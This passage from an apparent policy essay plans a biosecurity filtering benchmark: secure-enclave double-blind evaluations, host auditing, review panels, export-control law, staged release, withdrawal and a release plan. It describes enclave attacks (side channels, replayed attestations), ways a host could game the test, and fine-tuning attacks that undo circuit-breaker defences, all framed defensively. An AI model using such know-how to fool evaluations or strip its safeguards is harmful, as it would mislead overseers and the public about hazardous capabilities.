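OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial in 2024 that used only public material. Staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute took part. The trial used GPT-2, an open model, in place of Anthropic's own, and the test was a five-row sample of a biology dataset.

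On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such evaluation with real secrets on both sides, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit AI evaluator, tested the model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from MLCommons, which develops benchmarks, and some concerned chemical and biological hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

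The pilot fell short of the full design. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that AVERI could not inspect, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. Google also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the work of legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost.

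Enclaves have other known weaknesses:

- The manufacturer's signing secrets could leak, or the manufacturer could conspire with the cloud provider.
- Attackers have found several ways to extract data from enclaves or interfere with them, including side channels, which are measurable effects of a computation such as its timing.
- An old attestation may still look valid. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system whose attestations originally had no timestamp or random number from the user. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely.
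- Outsiders cannot inspect all of the software. CENSUS's *challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for ai* reviewed the same type of Google cloud machine that the pilot used. The basic protections worked as intended, but the source code for some of the firmware was not available.

Cost is not a serious obstacle for a short test. For *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that ran a compressed version of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors inside an enclave. They say this cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip, but their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply about 48 times. At 200 tokens per question, a test of 868 questions would still cost only about $10. Compression was a bigger problem, because the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9%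 at full precision. Newer enclaves that include a graphics chip avoid most of these problems. Trask and colleagues report an overhead of less than 5% for theirs.

For now, the host has to train the models on ordinary machines and can use an enclave only for the test. The pilot used one H100, on which a full *Deep Ignorance* run would take almost 1.8 years, and Trask and colleagues describe expanding to clusters of many machines as the next milestone. Using an enclave only for the test would still be useful if the questions belonged to someone else. For example, a biosecurity organisation could let the host's models take its test without showing the host the questions.

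### Trusting the host

Few organisations could host the runs, because each full run takes 128 H100 chips for about five days and the host has to store hazardous material securely. The university cluster behind TIRA had only 24 consumer graphics chips in 2023. A non-profit such as MLCommons would be more neutral than a developer but would need money to rent the chips. A government institute has experience with secrets, though foreign entrants may distrust it. The US government is preparing for this kind of work. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on evaluations in which the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential.

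An AI company has the chips and staff to run the entries, but it also builds models. It would see every entrant's filter and could use the best ones in its own products. That would be good for safety, but entrants who expected it might hold back their best work. More seriously, the company could train its models on the hidden questions or favour its own entry. It could also try dozens of filters in private and enter only the best. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer.

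A company that hosts the benchmark should not compete in it, and the rules should say whether the company may reuse the entries. It is safer still for the company to train the models while an independent body holds the questions and runs the test. The organiser should also publish how many attempts each team made.

Entrants cannot reproduce their scores without the labels and the questions, but outsiders can check the host in several ways:

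- An auditor can submit a filter that keeps everything, which should score about the same as the unfiltered baseline. The auditor can also submit one filter under two names. A large gap between the two scores would suggest either an error or a recipe too noisy to rank filters.
- An auditor can give the stored models the test again. This is cheap and would expose a misreported score, but not a model trained on the wrong documents.
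- An auditor can retrain a random sample of the models. If the host had trained three of 30 models incorrectly, retraining five would catch at least one of them 43% of the time, at a cost of about $234,000.
- Anyone can repeat the first round on a harmless subject for a few hundred dollars per filter. This would reveal honest mistakes in the recipe, but a dishonest host could behave well in the public round and cheat in the hidden one.

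An enclave can also sign a statement that links the hashes of the model, the questions and the test code to the score. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing such statements in a permanent log, so that nobody can later attach the score to a different model. The statement cannot show that the host trained the model on the right documents, so the auditor would still have to retrain a few models.

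## Reviewing, staging and withdrawing a release

Once the organiser has decided what to publish, what to restrict and what to run on its own machines, someone else should check the plan. An organiser that has spent a year building a benchmark will want to release it, and may not notice that this biases its risk estimate.

### The review panel

Five reviewers are probably enough for a biology benchmark: a virologist, a biosecurity specialist who studies attackers, a machine-learning researcher who has carried out fine-tuning attacks, a computer security expert and an export-control lawyer. None of them should work for the organiser, an entrant or the main funder. An organiser who cannot find five people without ties should disclose the ties. A larger panel would catch more mistakes, but each additional reviewer could also leak the material.

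The reviewers need each artefact as outsiders would receive it, along with everything the organiser has already released, because files that are harmless separately can be hazardous together. They also need the organiser's estimate of uplift for each kind of attacker. The best evidence would come from a trial attack. One reviewer could spend two days looking for hazardous material with the release and a current AI agent, while another does the same with the agent alone. Only the virologist and the biosecurity specialist need to read the most hazardous documents, and they can do this on the organiser's machines.

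No panel can read a large file in full, and a random sample can miss many hazardous documents. If reviewers read 300 documents from a file of 200,000 and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the file is hazardous, but that could still be almost 2,000 documents. The reviewers should also rank the file with the best classifier available and read the documents it ranks as most likely to be hazardous.

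Each reviewer should write down a verdict on every artefact before the panel meets, so that the first person to speak doesn't sway the others. The record should include the numbers behind each verdict, any disagreement, and the evidence that would change the decision. The organiser should publish only a summary, since a full explanation of why something is dangerous may itself be an information hazard.

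Any specialist should be able to strike out a single test question, as WMDP's experts could, but decisions on whole artefacts should require a majority. The lawyer can stop anything unlawful. The organiser may release less than the panel allows, but not more.

### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

The main US law here is the Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They apply to everything located in the United States and everything of US origin elsewhere. But BIS's *Part 734*, in the version of 17 August 2026, exempts unclassified information that is available to the public without limits on sharing it further, for instance on an open website. It also exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but no longer covers any results they decide to keep restricted.

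Posting a benchmark's hazard labels publicly would generally put them outside these regulations, but sharing the same labels with only twenty vetted researchers could bring them inside. This is a good reason to involve the lawyer before designing a restricted-access track, though not to publish dangerous material.

Whether material covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it. The regulations cover only information that counts as "technology", roughly, information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A list of labels on public papers may not qualify, but a detailed scoring guide for laboratory troubleshooting is more likely to. An organiser who is unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

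Giving controlled technology to a foreign researcher in the United States counts as an export to the researcher's home country, unless the researcher is a permanent resident or has protected status such as asylum. This applies even in a controlled workspace, because reading the material on a screen can count as receiving it.

The same problem can arise during the review. BIS treats a dataset as published when its makers submit it to journal reviewers or open-conference organisers, at home or abroad, and intend to make it public if it is accepted. That could cover a public proxy test, but not labels that are meant to stay private. Giving the review panel a binding veto could also be a problem, because research does not count as fundamental if the researchers have accepted restrictions for national security reasons. The rules make an allowance for voluntary review by the US government, but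 not specifically for review by a private panel. The lawyer should check the panel's terms before anyone signs them.

The State Department has separate rules for military items, and Li and colleagues had outside lawyers check WMDP against both sets of rules. Complying with US rules does not excuse an organiser from foreign law. For example, an organiser based in the European Union has to follow the EU's dual-use export regulation, which also exempts information in the public domain.

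US policy on dual-use biological research applies mainly as a condition of federal funding. The 2024 policy focuses on laboratory research with dangerous pathogens and toxins, so a text-only benchmark would probably fall outside it. In May 2025, however, the president signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace it. An organiser with federal funding should therefore get the current terms from the funder.

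Guidance such as the STREAM reporting standard is voluntary unless a contract or grant requires it. It is still worth following, because the law was not written for filtering benchmarks and permits some unwise releases.

### Releasing in steps

Waiting is valuable even when immediate release looks beneficial, because an organiser can publish a restricted file at any time but cannot restrict it again after publication.

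Suppose an organiser thinks it equally likely that publishing some labels would cause 40 net expected deaths over ten years or prevent 60. On average, publishing now would prevent 10. If a year of testing would show which case is true, the organiser could wait and publish only in the good case. The delay would lose a tenth of the benefit, so waiting would prevent 0.5 × 54 = 27 deaths on average. But if the organiser learned nothing during the year, waiting would prevent only 9. Delay is therefore useful only if the organiser uses it to do something that could change the decision.

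For this reason, each step needs a condition that the organiser writes down in advance, before there is a deadline to meet.

| Step | What the organiser releases | Condition for taking the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Methods and overall scores from a pilot | Reviewers find no search terms or instructions that would let someone rebuild the private material |
| 2 | Labels for a harmless subject and a test of proxy knowledge | Specialists clear every question, and the trial attack finds nothing that the AI agent could not find alone |
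| 3 | Hazard labels, for vetted researchers only | The lawyer clears the arrangement, an outside team fails to get the labels out of the workspace, and the organiser successfully shuts down a test account |

If a condition fails, the organiser can stop there and still have something useful. For example, completing the second step is enough to run a public contest on the harmless subject.

A restricted item might later become safe to publish because attackers no longer need it. For example, the panel could test whether an AI agent using only public sources can reproduce 90% of the hazard labels with little effort. If it can, keeping the labels secret offers little protection, although publishing them would still draw attention to the documents.

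### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI companies recently faced a similar decision about discoveries in cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

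They disclosed that the weaknesses are mathematical, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They withheld their methods and exactly when they found the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. The disclosure showed which standards defenders should move to without revealing how to exploit the old ones.

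The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who say the companies did so. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all of them complied. The joint statement mentions no pause. According to the Reuters sources, the NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

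Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports coordinated disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. However, two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument that discoveries may not stay in a few laboratories.

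An organiser can apply her distinction by continuing to test filters while withholding the labels. However, delay alone does less to make hazard labels safe than it does in cryptography, because people can't fix a weakness in the human body the way they can replace weak encryption. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption standards in the first half of 2027.

The case also shows that a warning without technical details can have large effects. Reuters reports that the public announcement on 2 December caused a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. An organiser who announces that an item is too dangerous to publish should expect people to look for it.

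### Withdrawing an item

Suppose a virologist notices, six months after release, that one question in an 868-question public test reveals more than the panel realised. The organiser should take the file down immediately. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face keep earlier versions of a file, so the organiser also has to remove the old version from the project's history.

The replacement test should omit more than the dangerous question, because anyone with an old copy could otherwise find that question by comparing the two versions. The organiser could, for example, also remove 39 harmless questions on similar topics. A specialist might still recognise the dangerous one, but a novice would have much more trouble. Regular revisions would make the change less conspicuous, especially if the organiser has always stated that revisions may remove questions for quality, copyright or safety reasons.

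Such a general notice is honest, but an organiser could abuse it to hide embarrassing mistakes or drop questions that a favoured entrant got wrong. The panel should therefore see the real reason and confirm publicly that the withdrawal was justified.

Scores from different versions of a test are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues changed WMDP after its first release, and one chart in their paper still shows results from the original version. If the organiser has stored every model's answers, it can recalculate the old scores on the remaining 828 questions without rerunning the models. Without this correction, removing 40 typical questions would usually change a score of 35% by only about a third of a percentage point. If the organiser adds new questions, it has to test the stored models on them, which takes very little compute compared with training.

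If a public corpus pool contains a hazardous web page, it is usually better to leave the page in. Removing it would identify it to anyone who compared the two versions of the pool, and the page would still be on the web. The organiser can instead ask the website's owner privately to take it down.

If the dangerous item is in the restricted-access track, the organiser can close access and ask anyone with a copy to delete it. Withdrawing a public file mostly protects against people who have not yet found it. If attackers arrive at a steady rate over ten years, taking the file down after six months could keep it from 95% of them, provided no copy reappears. But if 500 people have downloaded it and each has a 1% chance of reposting it, the chance that none does is less than 1%.

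Withdrawing a release is worthwhile even if copies remain elsewhere, because an obscure copy is harder to find than an official download. But withdrawal cannot remove the information from a classifier already trained on the labels, from a language model whose training data included the test, or from the memory of people who have read it.

### A release plan for a biology benchmark

The following plan is for the two-round contest described earlier. The first round uses small models, with medicine as the harmless subject. The final uses full-size models and hidden biology labels.

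| Artefact | Arrangement | Reason | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus pool | Public, with no hazard scores or marks | It consists of public web pages, and every entrant has to start from it | An attacker can run any stolen filter on it |
| Hazard labels | Medical labels public; biology labels on the host's machines, with workspace access for 20 vetted researchers | Most entrants need the biology labels only for their code to learn from | A user or intruder leaks them |
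| Keep-lists | Medical lists public; the crude biology filter's list for registered users; finalists' lists private until the host deletes them after an audit | Subtracting an accurate list from the pool would reveal the hazardous documents | A thief takes several lists before deletion and combines them |
| Hazard classifier | A crude blocklist for registered users; finalists' code public; their trained filters only in the workspace | Small developers get a usable filter, and others can inspect the winning method | Someone with other labels trains the winning code |
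| Capability tests | The 868-question version of WMDP public; a more hazardous test held by a biosecurity organisation | Anyone can check the public score, and the private test shows whether the proxy ranks filters correctly | Entrants tune filters to the public questions, or the private test leaks |
| Trained models | The unfiltered and crudely filtered models public; finalists' models on the host's machines | Researchers can study filtering, and attackers can already download stronger models | Comparing the two public models gives a rough ranking of documents |
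| Scores | Overall scores public, with margins of error; scores by topic only for the entrant concerned | Readers can see who won without learning what the winner missed | An entrant publishes its own scores by topic |

The arrangement for the models is the most debatable. Publishing the unfiltered model should help attackers very little. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they reached 50% on WMDP's public biology test and did not try to match the best models of that size, so a similar baseline would be a poor choice for an attacker.

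The finalists' models are different because their filters learned from private labels. A filtered model should predict a removed document slightly worse than the unfiltered model, so an attacker with both models could use the gap as a hazard score. The signal from one document among 410 million is probably weak, but nobody seems to have measured it for this purpose. The host could ask an outside team to try recovering the private labels this way, and publish the finalists' models if the team does no better than it would with a public classifier. Until then, researchers can send their fine-tuning attacks to the host.

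Adding circuit breaking to the public baseline would not make it much safer. O'Brien and colleagues found that even further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid that defence, though it did not restore the missing knowledge to their filtered models.

The pilot's methods and scores would come out first, followed by the pool, the medical labels and the public test. The workspace would open last. The crudely filtered model needs one more full training run, which would bring the training cost of a 30-entry contest to about $336,000.

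The most serious remaining risk is a leak of the biology labels. At the 3% yearly risk assumed earlier for a workspace with 20 users, the chance of a leak is about 14% over five years and 6% over two. Before the contest opens, the organiser should therefore set a date for deleting the labels. Once the labels are deleted, nobody could rerun the final exactly, so the audit and any independent replication must finish by that date.
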